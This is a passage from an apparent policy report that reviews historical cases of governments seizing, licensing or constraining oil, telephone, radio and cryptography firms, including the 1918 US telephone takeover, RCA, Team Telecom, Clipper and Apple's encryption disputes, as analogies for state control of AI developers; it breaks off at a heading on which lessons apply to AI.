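In 1948 the Saudi government asked Aramco for a larger share of the profits, and in December 1950 the company agreed to an equal split. Mahdavi calculates that from 1943 to 1951 the Saudi state received 62 percent of the oil revenue it divided with the United States, while Iran received 27 percent of the revenue it divided with Britain. He argues that the Saudi deal delayed nationalization by more than two decades. But Aramco could settle cheaply, because American tax law let it pay the Saudi government money that it would otherwise have owed the US Treasury. The Anglo-Iranian company had no such arrangement, and its largest shareholder was the British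 government.

The United States in the 1970s faced the same high prices and public anger at oil companies as many countries that nationalized. It used price controls, and in 1980 Congress passed a tax on windfall profits. The government took money and pricing decisions from the companies but not their property.

In the next period of high prices, several governments chose measures between a tax and a takeover. In December 2006 Shell's share of Sakhalin-2, a project in Russia's far east, fell from 55 to 27.5 percent after an environmental agency threatened the project's licence. Stroebel and van Benthem report that the $7.5 billion price was thought to be far below market value. Venezuela demanded control of several foreign projects in 2007. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, while Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil stayed as minority partners. Kazakhstan's government suspended work on the Kashagan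 field in August 2007, also citing environmental violations, and settled a few months later for a larger state share.

Tax claims and licence threats preceded every kind of outcome, so on their own they are weak evidence that a takeover is coming. Two signs from the famous cases are more specific. Mexico passed a law authorizing expropriation well before its dispute peaked, and Russia blocked Yukos from paying the debt it was supposedly trying to collect. Even these signs may have appeared in forgotten disputes that ended peacefully. None of the statistical studies counts disputes that did not end in a takeover, so their yearly takeover rates could be a starting point for a forecast but do not show what share of disputes end in a takeover.

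Kennedy lists Kobrin's four explanations for the decline of expropriation after the mid-1970s: governments had already taken most of the mines and oil fields, memories of colonial rule were fading, countries needed foreign capital, and officials had become skilled enough to control companies through regulation. Kobrin thought the last was the most important. This complicates Vernon's theory, because a state that learns how an industry works becomes better able to seize it but also has less need to.

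### Where the comparison with AI fails

An oil field cannot move, and its oil remains useful for decades. An AI developer's data centres cannot move either, but its researchers can, and a copy of a model's weights fits on ordinary storage equipment. A frontier model also loses much of its value when a better one appears, sometimes within months. A government that seizes today's model still needs someone to build the next one, so the developer regains some bargaining power with every generation. Vernon's theory describes a company that makes one large investment and then waits for returns, so it is a poor fit for AI developers, which must keep reinvesting.

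Most of the oil companies in these studies were foreign. Foreigners held more than 85 percent of the shares in 94 percent of the petroleum subsidiaries that developing countries expropriated. These owners had few voters on their side, though their home governments could impose embargoes or worse. In a dispute with Washington, Anthropic or OpenAI would have no foreign power to protect it, but it has American courts, investors and customers. Yukos, the only domestic company of the five, is a warning about how a government can use tax and criminal law against such a company, but Russian courts gave it far less protection than Judge Lin gave Anthropic in 2026.

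Expertise mattered in oil too. Çakır Melek found that output per worker, relative to the American level, fell by 30 to 60 percent after takeovers in Algeria, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. Some of the decline came from hiring more local workers, and OPEC members sometimes limited their production deliberately. But in her model of Venezuela, which reproduces about 80 percent of the change in productivity, the loss of skilled foreign workers is an important cause.

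The damage in Venezuela also began long before the state took over in 1975. Exploration and employment started to decline in 1957, which she attributes to companies expecting nationalization. According to her model, a sudden takeover would have cost the country less in the long run. Falling investment can therefore be an early sign that owners expect to lose control, although companies also cut exploration for ordinary commercial reasons.

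Oil-producing states could eventually replace the people they lost. Foreigners held 98 percent of the managerial and engineering jobs in Algeria's oil industry in 1962 and 28 percent in 1971. A government taking over an AI developer could not wait nine years, because the methods would change many times in that period and rival companies would be trying to hire the same few researchers.

The governments that took over oil companies mostly wanted revenue, while the American disputes of 2026 were about who could use a model and when. The strong link between oil prices and takeovers therefore has no exact equivalent in AI. The closest equivalent may be a sudden jump in a model's military or cyber abilities, which would make control more valuable to a government even if the developer's profits stayed the same.

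## Telephone and radio: emergency powers, patents and licences

American communications history is a closer comparison for AI than oil is, because the US government dealt largely with domestic companies and wanted security, secrecy or control of a technology it relied on. It ran the telephone network for a year during the First World War and then helped create a radio company. More recently, it has attached security conditions to telecommunications licences.

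### The campaign for a public telephone system

By 1913 the United States was the only major country with a privately owned telephone system. Postmasters general had been asking Congress to take over the telegraph since the 1840s. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), members introduced more than seventy bills and committees approved the idea sixteen times, but none of the bills became law. For decades, then, a new bill did not mean that a takeover was imminent.

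Pressure for public ownership grew under Albert Burleson, who became postmaster general in 1913 and wanted the government to own the telephone network as well as the telegraph. AT&T, the largest telephone company, was then under antitrust investigation for buying up its rivals. It settled in December 1913 by promising to stop buying direct competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. The settlement drew President Woodrow Wilson's attention away from public ownership, and AT&T kept control of its network for more than four years.

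The war revived the idea of government control of telephones. Wilson took over the radio stations in April 1917 and the railroads that December, using laws that Congress had passed before the country entered the war. He had no such clear authority over telephones. A bill for permanent control died in committee in early 1918, but on June 27 its sponsor introduced another that would limit control to the duration of the war. Telegraph workers planned to strike on July 8, and the bill's supporters argued that a strike could cripple the war effort.

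The House committee heard only three witnesses, all of them cabinet members who favoured permanent public ownership. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) reproduces their testimony. Secretary of War Newton Baker conceded that a takeover was not "a military necessity at this minute" but said it could easily become one. When a congressman asked how long government control should continue, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels replied that "it ought to last forever".

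Wilson promised to use the power only if the telegraph workers went on strike. The House passed the bill 222 to 4, and he signed it on July 16. The union had already called off its strike, but on July 22 Wilson announced that he was taking over the telegraph and telephone systems. The government gained control at midnight on July 31, which was 34 days after the bill was introduced.

The final step was surprisingly quick after a public campaign that had lasted years. The best warnings were the takeovers of radio and the railroads and Wilson's support for the bill. His assurance about the strike meant little, because the bill let him act whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defence.

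### Why AT&T cooperated

It is unclear whether AT&T wanted the takeover. The FCC's investigators found no record that the company had supported or opposed the bill. Its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, later said he had tried to attend the hearings but the committees had refused him. Once the law passed, AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, told colleagues that he had never felt so helpless. He feared the company could not raise money for expansion. The head of Western Union told Vail that the takeover was his "salvation", because the government could raise his rates.

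The terms made it easy for the companies to cooperate. The proclamation (President of the United States, 1918) left their managers in place and allowed dividends to continue. An owner who thought the government's compensation too low could take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest. AT&T did not need to sue, because on October 5 Burleson accepted a contract that the company had proposed. The government would cover AT&T's operating costs, taxes and interest, and guarantee its usual dividend of eight dollars a share. From January 1919 a board of industry executives ran the network, with an AT&T vice president as chairman.

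Burleson raised prices, although advocates of public ownership had promised lower ones. In August 1918 he introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for new connections, which AT&T had long wanted, and cut it to $3.50 after the armistice. Long-distance rates rose by 20 percent in January 1919, and local rates rose in March. Janson and Yoo estimate that the increases totaled roughly $50 million.

Ten states obtained injunctions against the new local rates. AT&T's lawyers quietly prepared much of the government's defence, and the US Supreme Court upheld the rates on June 2, 1919. The Court also held that judges could not examine whether conditions had justified the takeover or whether the president's motives were proper. If Congress passed a similar wartime law for AI, a developer might not get the kind of inquiry into the government's motives that helped Anthropic against the Pentagon's blacklisting.

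The network lost money even with higher rates because its costs had risen faster. The government owed AT&T $13 million under the contract, and the company forgave $4 million of it.

Clarence Mackay, who ran the Commercial Cable Company, refused to combine his undersea cables with Western Union's. In December 1918 Burleson put Western Union in charge of Mackay's cables, and when Commercial Cable continued to resist, he removed its officers and directors from control in March 1919. Under the same law, AT&T's managers had kept running their company and influenced national policy. The easy terms a government gives a cooperative company are a poor guide to how it would treat one that refused.

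### How the companies got their networks back

Burleson hoped to keep the telephones under government control permanently. But consumers disliked the higher rates, state regulators had lost their power to set local prices, and telephone workers in New England went on strike in April 1919. In May, Vail asked Congress to return the network, and he lobbied harder once the Supreme Court had approved the new rates. Congress agreed, and that control ended on July 31, 1919, a year after it began. The higher rates stayed in force for up to four more months.

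The 1919 vote ended government control well before the law's own end date. Wilson wrote after the armistice that his authority would expire once he proclaimed the ratification of a peace treaty, according to the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*. The Senate then rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not make peace with Germany until 1921, so the law would have let the government keep the network for about two more years. The end date still helped the companies, because Burleson needed a new law to make control permanent and no longer had enough support for one.

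Janson and Yoo argue from the losses that governments are bad at running industries with fast-changing technology and a constant need for new capital. The FCC's investigators instead blamed the contract, pointing out that the same managers ran the network before, during and after government control. The investigators explain the deficit better, since the contract guaranteed AT&T a return and so gave it less reason to hold down costs. But Janson and Yoo's warning applies even more strongly to AI developers.

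Some effects of government control lasted after the network's return. Burleson had ordered competing telephone companies to merge where possible and approved 34 such mergers, reversing the policy behind AT&T's 1913 settlement. AT&T's share of the market rose from about half in 1907 to 80 percent by 1934, partly because the year of government control had helped to remove some of its competitors permanently.

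### A radio company to suit the Navy

The Navy's control of radio was stricter than the Post Office's control of telephones. The Navy took more than fifty commercial stations into its own network and closed the others, along with all amateur stations. After the armistice, Daniels backed a bill to give the Navy permanent control. Congress dropped the bill, partly out of anger that the Navy had been buying radio companies. The Navy then turned to a private company to get some of what it wanted.

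General Electric (GE) made the Alexanderson alternator, a machine powerful enough to send reliable radio messages across an ocean. In early 1919 the British Marconi company was negotiating for exclusive use of it. Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters, and later another $1 million towards GE's development costs. Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables, and American naval officers feared that the sale would let it dominate long-distance radio too.

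*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) gives the fullest account of the Navy's intervention in GE's talks with Marconi. On April 4, 1919, the acting navy secretary, Franklin Roosevelt, asked GE to confer with the Navy before reaching a final agreement with Marconi. Rear Admiral William Bullard and another officer, Stanford Hooper, met GE's directors in New York on April 7 and 8. Bullard told Owen Young, who led the talks for GE, that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. According to the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, Young became convinced after long questioning that it would be unpatriotic to go on with the British deal. The directors voted to end the negotiations.

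Howeth describes appeals to patriotism but no legal order. The evidence for Wilson's role is thin, because nobody examined it closely until 1929, after both he and Bullard had died. Howeth was a retired naval captain and may have given the Navy too much credit, although he also describes its later failures at length.

GE had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer. Naval officers helped it draft a charter for a new company and promised to ask Congress for a monopoly on long-distance radio. Daniels declined to sign without first consulting his colleagues and Congress. GE went ahead anyway, but it needed the stations and patents of American Marconi, which the British company controlled.

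American Marconi had received warnings for years. In 1915 the State Department refused to help it expand in South America because of its foreign ties. Around the start of the war, its general manager, Edward Nally, asked why it got so few government orders. Hooper told him that "there are a lot of things about your company we do not like" and advised him to end British control. By 1919 the government held the company's main stations. British Marconi sold its 364,826 American Marconi shares to GE that September, partly because it expected Congress to restrict foreign ownership.

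GE incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on October 17, 1919. RCA's rules required every director and officer to be a US citizen and let foreigners hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. They also allowed the government to take part in the company's administration if the directors agreed. The board invited Wilson to choose a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, and he approved Bullard.

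GE gained a great deal from giving up the British sale:

- two million ordinary shares in RCA and about 135,000 preferred shares
- free use of RCA's radio patents
- an exclusive American sales agent for its radio equipment, since RCA agreed not to manufacture its own
- a large part in a company that had a near monopoly of American long-distance radio

Patents soon made the company more powerful. The government had protected manufacturers from patent lawsuits during the war, but that protection ended when the war did. Several companies held patents on the vacuum tube, a component needed for better radios, so none could legally make the best version alone. In January 1920 the Navy urged GE and AT&T to settle the problem. They agreed to share their patents that July, and for more than two years GE was the only American company that could legally make the tube for public sale.

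RCA did not act as the Navy had intended. It refused to sell tubes to rival radio operators or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or services. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that some people at RCA were determined to exercise a monopoly. The company also refused to share its patents in return for a licence to use the government's. Bullard's presence at board meetings did not give the Navy control over any of these decisions.

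RCA shows that a company can suit a government's aims without being subordinate to it. GE's consent was real, because it profited and could have refused. British Marconi's consent is more doubtful, because it sold under the threat of new laws and while the government controlled its American subsidiary's stations. The negotiations took six months, but the government had been signalling its objection to foreign ownership for four years. The change lasted, and in the Radio Act of 1927 Congress applied a similar one-fifth limit on foreign voting shares to companies seeking radio licences.

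### Security conditions in telecom licences

A company generally needs the FCC's permission to carry telephone or internet traffic between the United States and other countries. If the company has significant foreign ownership, the FCC usually asks a group of agencies known as Team Telecom to look for security risks. Oriishi notes in a study of licence records that the executive branch has advised the FCC in this way for more than twenty years. For most of that time the review had no basis in statute or regulation, and companies had little insight into it, according to Kelley Drye's *President Formalizes Executive Agency Review of FCC Applications and Licenses*.

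President Trump gave the group a formal structure in April 2020 with the *Executive Order on Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*. Its members are the attorney general and the secretaries of defence and homeland security. The committee can advise the FCC to grant a licence, grant it with conditions, or deny it. If the agencies cannot agree on a denial or on unusual conditions, they send a recommendation to the president (FCC, 2020). The order allows 120 days for a first review and 90 more for a second, but the 120 days begin only when the committee's chair decides that the applicant's answers are complete.

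The conditions are set out in a signed letter or a longer security agreement. They commonly give officials access to buildings and records, require government approval of a security officer, limit which employees can access the network, and require reports or outside audits. In 2003 Global Crossing, an owner of undersea cables, accepted such an agreement so that a Singaporean company could buy a majority of its shares. Officials could visit its American operations centre on 30 minutes' notice, and only US citizens the government had screened could handle surveillance requests.

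Large American companies have accepted conditions too. Google and Meta wanted to open a cable between the United States and Hong Kong, but Team Telecom objected in 2020. The companies dropped the Hong Kong connection and applied to use the cable's links to Taiwan and the Philippines. Under their 2021 agreements, they must assess risks to sensitive data every year and be able to stop traffic within 24 hours.

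A company can in theory refuse these terms, but it may then lose the licence. Once it signs, the terms are enforceable. The FCC fined the satellite communications company Marlink for breaking its commitments and imposed a compliance plan, the National Law Review reports. A separate committee that reviews foreign investments enforces similar agreements. It issued more penalties in 2023 and 2024 than in the previous five decades, including one of $60 million against a telecommunications company, according to Mondaq's *FCC Enforces Team Telecom Mitigation Commitments Against Marlink*.

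The 2020 order also made licences less secure. Before it, the agencies sought to revoke a licence only when a company broke its agreement, according to the law firm HWG (2020). Now a majority of the committee can vote to review any existing licence for new risks, even if the company has complied with every condition. The committee can then recommend further conditions or revocation, and the FCC decides.

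The agencies used the new power less than a week after Trump signed the order, when they recommended revoking the licences of China Telecom's American subsidiary. Senators from both parties had already asked the FCC to review the licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations to Provide*, so there was a public sign beforehand. The FCC took written arguments from the company and revoked the licences in October 2021, about 18 months after the recommendation. It cited both the risk of Chinese government control and breaches of a 2007 security agreement. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022.

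These agreements are the best example in this section of lasting control without ownership. Unlike the telephone takeover, they do not expire when a war ends, and a company that depends on its licence has little power to renegotiate them. They are also partly consensual, and most concern who can access a network rather than how the company runs its business.

The pre-release review of AI models also began without a statute. An informal review can last for decades, and a government that later writes down the rules may expand its powers at the same time. AI developers that ask for a formal process should therefore check whether officials could reopen an approval after granting it.

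### The disputed case of Qwest

Joseph Nacchio, who ran the Denver telephone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA asked Qwest for help with surveillance at a meeting on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. He said that he refused because he believed the request was illegal, and that the agency then denied Qwest contracts the company had expected to win, including a share of Groundbreaker, a large programme to outsource part of the NSA's computer and telephone systems.

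Nacchio made this claim in his defense against criminal charges. Prosecutors accused him of selling Qwest shares in early 2001 when he knew the company was likely to miss its financial targets. He argued that he had been optimistic because he expected valuable secret contracts. A jury convicted him of 19 counts of insider trading in April 2007. An appeals panel overturned the conviction in 2008, but the full court restored it the next year, and he went to prison.

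The conviction is a reason to doubt Nacchio, who had much to gain from the story, but it does not prove the story false. The jury decided whether he had traded illegally, and no court has ruled on whether the NSA retaliated.

Some evidence supports the first half of his account. Court papers released in October 2007 describe an interview in which James Payne, who had managed Qwest's government business, said that the NSA had made a request and that Nacchio had raised legal objections. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest had also refused to give the NSA customers' calling records after the September 11 attacks, and that the agency had suggested refusing could affect Qwest's chances of future classified work. Nacchio's lawyer confirmed that Qwest had refused.

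The evidence for punishment is much weaker. Another group of companies won Groundbreaker in July 2001, but Qwest could have lost for ordinary reasons such as price or technical quality. The NSA's records of how it judged the bids would help settle the question. They would support Nacchio if Qwest's rating dropped suddenly after the February meeting without a technical explanation, and count against him if the rating was already low before it.

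Even if Nacchio was right that Qwest lost business for refusing the NSA, the agency did not gain control of the company, which could still refuse. Outsiders learned of his claim only six years later, when a court released papers from his criminal case. If an agency punishes an AI developer by quietly choosing another supplier for secret work, the developer may be unable to prove it, and even its executives may never know why it lost the work.

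## Cryptography: the state against private researchers and firms

Until the 1970s, governments employed almost everyone who did serious work in cryptography. Since then the US government has repeatedly tried to restrict what private researchers publish and what companies sell, and it has often failed. But when it backed down, it usually kept some restrictions. Britain is still defending an order that requires Apple to keep some customers' data readable.

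### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history it released decades later.

The following July, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium on the subject when one of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that it might be violating arms export law, which covered cryptography. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the IEEE went ahead, professors presented some of their students' papers so that universities would provide legal backing, and the government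 took no action.

A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, but his employer, the NSA, had similar aims. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes a visit by two NSA officials in April 1977 to the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The officials suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had looked for such an authority two years earlier and found none, and the officials later said they would have to get a law passed.

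In April 1978 the government used an existing law to silence George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. On April 21 he received an order forbidding him to discuss the device with anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. Davida also had to name the people he had given his technical report to, although his department might already have sent it to anyone who asked. His chancellor protested, newspapers across the country covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order eight weeks later.

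At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners received an order covering their voice scrambler, which would cost about $100. Time reported that they had already refused research contracts and then consultancies from the NSA. An NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that the agency's research and communications security staff opposed the order because the device used well-known techniques. The operations staff wanted the order, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, agreed with them. This is evidence of a real disagreement over security, although an order that followed two refusals looks like retaliation. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October, after less than six months.

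### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

Both orders relied on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. An inventor normally gets a patent in exchange for publishing the invention, and the act lets the government stop both. The House committee's report and the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* set out the procedure:

1. Patent Office examiners check applications against lists of sensitive technologies that defence agencies supply.
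2. The agencies inspect any application that matches.
3. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. It has no power to overrule that opinion.
4. The order lasts for a year, and the agency can renew it for as long as it thinks the national interest requires. Orders can run longer without renewal during a war or a declared national emergency.
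5. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation from the agency.

An inventor who objects to a secrecy order first asks the Patent Office to lift or change it. But the office forwards such petitions to the relevant defence agency for a decision, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy and License To Export* (2025). The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors had filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested.

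The government still uses the act. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's collection of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders, and the NSA requested two. None covered a private inventor. The Federation of American Scientists considers orders against private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain speech in advance. Most orders cause no public dispute because the inventor usually works for the government or one of its contractors.

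The act would be a weak tool against an AI developer because it applies only to inventions in patent applications. A developer can avoid it by keeping a method as a trade secret or by publishing without seeking a patent. Inman said that secrecy would never have become an issue if Davida had sent his work to a journal instead.

### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

After the two withdrawals, Inman asked researchers to cooperate. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director, and he spoke publicly the following January. He argued that published research could help foreign governments improve their codes or attack American ones. *Science* reported that the NSA would like powers similar to those the government had over atomic energy information, which is secret from the moment anyone creates it, but Congress did not grant them.

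The NSA also tried to gain influence through research funding. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman called him the next day to offer NSA money. Adleman did not want it, because he feared the agency might later classify his work. The NSF approved his grant that December, but required him to show it any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. The NSF's wish to support open research limited the NSA's influence but did not eliminate it.

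Meanwhile the American Council on Education had set up a study group that included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors send the NSA their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency's objections could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Only Davida dissented, warning that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

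Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It raised security concerns about two and resolved both with the authors. He adds that the field then had only a few dozen researchers, publishing fewer than a hundred papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject well. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

That worry was reasonable, because voluntary review worked only if everyone with a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. But a copy had already gone to an outside reader, and the programmer John Gilmore posted the paper online.

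### Pretty Good Privacy

In January 1991 a Senate crime bill urged communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, hurried to finish Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, before such a rule could become law. He gave it to friends, and in June one of them put it on the internet.

According to The Independent, federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann from 1993 over whether he had exported a munition without a licence. His lawyer said he had never intentionally exported the program. In 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book. The government did not restrict books, so a foreign reader could scan the pages and rebuild the program, which made the export rule look arbitrary.

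The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reports that one of them stressed that the law had not changed. A conviction would have been difficult because someone else had posted the program. But Zimmermann had spent three years under threat of prison, so the investigation may have deterred other programmers.

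### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. Telephone makers would install it to give their customers strong encryption, while the government kept a copy of each chip's key and split it between two agencies. Police with a warrant could collect both halves and listen to calls. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

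Each Clipper device sent an extra block of data at the start of a call. The block contained a short checksum and the key for that call, which was encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own key could recover it. The receiving chip refused to decode the call unless the checksum was correct, which was supposed to stop users from removing the block.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in this design. The checksum was 16 bits long, so it had only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks and test them on a chip until one passed. The other party's chip would accept the false block, but the police would recover nothing useful from it. Blaze's equipment took about 40 minutes to find such a block, which was too long for a telephone call but practical for email.

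The flaw embarrassed the government but did not end Clipper by itself. A longer checksum would have blocked the attack, and users who wanted to avoid police access could already encrypt their messages with another program first. Few people wanted to buy a telephone whose key the government held, and foreign customers had even less reason to. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who had introduced a bill to loosen controls on encryption exports, and offered to explore alternatives. Clipper had failed commercially by 1996.

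### Export limits and the Bernstein case

Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* identifies Clipper and export restrictions as the two main encryption disputes of the early 1990s. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export some mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Companies such as Netscape therefore sold a strong version of their software at home and a weak one abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number. In 1995, a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with computers at his research institute.

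In late 1996 the government began allowing 56-bit keys for companies that promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He challenged the rules in court in 1995, arguing that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint on speech. The government replied that it was controlling what the code could do, not the ideas in it.

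A district judge agreed with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel did too, by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to justify a refusal in court. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before that hearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old rules.

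In September 1999 the White House announced it would drop most of the limits on encryption exports. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. The 40-bit limit for easy export had shaped the market for about eight years. According to New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat*, policymakers had accepted by the end of the 1990s that strong encryption was good for the economy, internet security and civil liberties.

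### Lavabit and the San Bernardino iPhone

In June 2013 the FBI obtained court orders against Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to investigate a single customer, Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA documents. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted installing the FBI's monitoring device, and the court then ordered him to hand over the keys that protected all his customers' connections. He offered to collect Snowden's data himself, but prosecutors refused. He then delivered the keys printed in tiny type on 11 pages. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy.

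Levison complied in August and closed the service the next day, so the government lost the source of information it wanted. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding because he had not raised his main arguments in time.

Apple had more money, and its dispute was more public. It had begun selling phones that it could not unlock, and the FBI's director complained about this in an October 2014 speech. On February 16, 2016, the government obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help investigators guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other phones and that the government would ask for it again.

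The day before the March hearing, the Justice Department announced that an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it withdrew its request because the method had worked. Apple did not have to write the software, but the FBI got the data and avoided an unfavourable precedent. The department's inspector general later found poor communication within the FBI, where one unit knew of a contractor that had nearly finished a method before the government went to court.

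### Britain's order to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to give the authorities data. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. Apple publicly opposed plans to strengthen the act in January 2024. A year later it received a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to iCloud data on users' devices so that Apple cannot read the data.

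The Washington Post revealed the demand in February 2025. That month Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and announced no way for officials to read the protected data. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that Apple's response effectively complied with the notice.

Apple also brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. A judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describes what happened next. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued another order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

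The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one. The judges said that anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew this (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027.

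| Episode | First warning | Time to resolution | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE symposium | Meyer's letter, July 1977 | About 3 months | The researchers |
| Davida's device | NSA visit to the NSF, April 1977 | 8 weeks from the order | Davida |
| Nicolai's scrambler | NSA offers to the inventors | Under 6 months from the order | The inventors |
| Review of papers | Inman's interview, October 1978 | Over 2 years | A compromise |
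| PGP | Senate bill, January 1991 | About 3 years from the start of the investigation | Zimmermann |
| Clipper | The same Senate bill | About 3 years from the announcement | Industry and users |
| Export limits and Bernstein | Licence demand, 1992 | Nearly 8 years to the new rules | Mostly industry and researchers |
| Lavabit | Sealed court orders, June 2013 | About 2 months | The FBI in court, but the service closed |
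| San Bernardino iPhone | FBI director's speech, October 2014 | 6 weeks from the order | Apple kept its policy, and the FBI got the data |
| Britain and Apple | Apple's objection, January 2024 | Still open after nearly 2 years | Britain so far, since the feature is gone there |

The list probably exaggerates how often the state fails, because it includes only disputes that became public. It would miss an inventor who obeyed a secrecy order or a company that quietly weakened a product.

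### Why the state retreated

Publication best explains why the government retreated quickly. Inman conceded that the Davida order had tried to hold a line "that had clearly already been passed". PGP had been online for about two years before the investigation began. Punishing its author could not remove copies from foreign computers, so the state's remaining aim was to deter other authors.

**Foreign suppliers** made the export limits increasingly pointless. American negotiators responded by persuading 32 other countries in December 1998 to accept limits on strong mass-market encryption, but several European governments had little enthusiasm for enforcing them. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Washington relaxed its own rules about a year after the agreement.

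**Commercial demand** probably mattered most in 2000. Online shops and banks needed encryption, American companies were losing foreign orders, and more than 250 House members had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the limits. The looser limits stayed in place after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls, but the Bush administration did not support him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Demand mattered much less in the 1970s, when few businesses bought encryption.

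Courts had a mixed record of protecting researchers and firms. Four months after the 1999 Bernstein ruling, the White House announced that it would loosen the export rules on encryption, and officials may have wanted to avoid a final defeat in court. But no court had blocked the rules as a whole, and courts sided with the government against Lavabit. Litigation helped most when it forced officials to explain themselves in public or risk an unfavorable precedent.

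**Divided agencies** gave researchers allies inside the government. The NSF kept funding open cryptography, and the NSA's own specialists disagreed about Nicolai. In Britain, the Financial Times quoted an official in the technology department who thought the Home Office would have to back down because its demand had angered the US vice president. Such divisions can delay or soften a measure, but the more determined department can try again, as the Home Office reportedly did with a second order.

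The state also gave up more easily when it had another way to get what it wanted. The FBI abandoned its case against Apple once a contractor could open the phone. The NSA lost the public argument over export limits but still aimed to read foreign messages. Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 described an agency programme, costing about $250 million a year, to weaken commercial encryption products and standards.

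### Which reasons hold for AI

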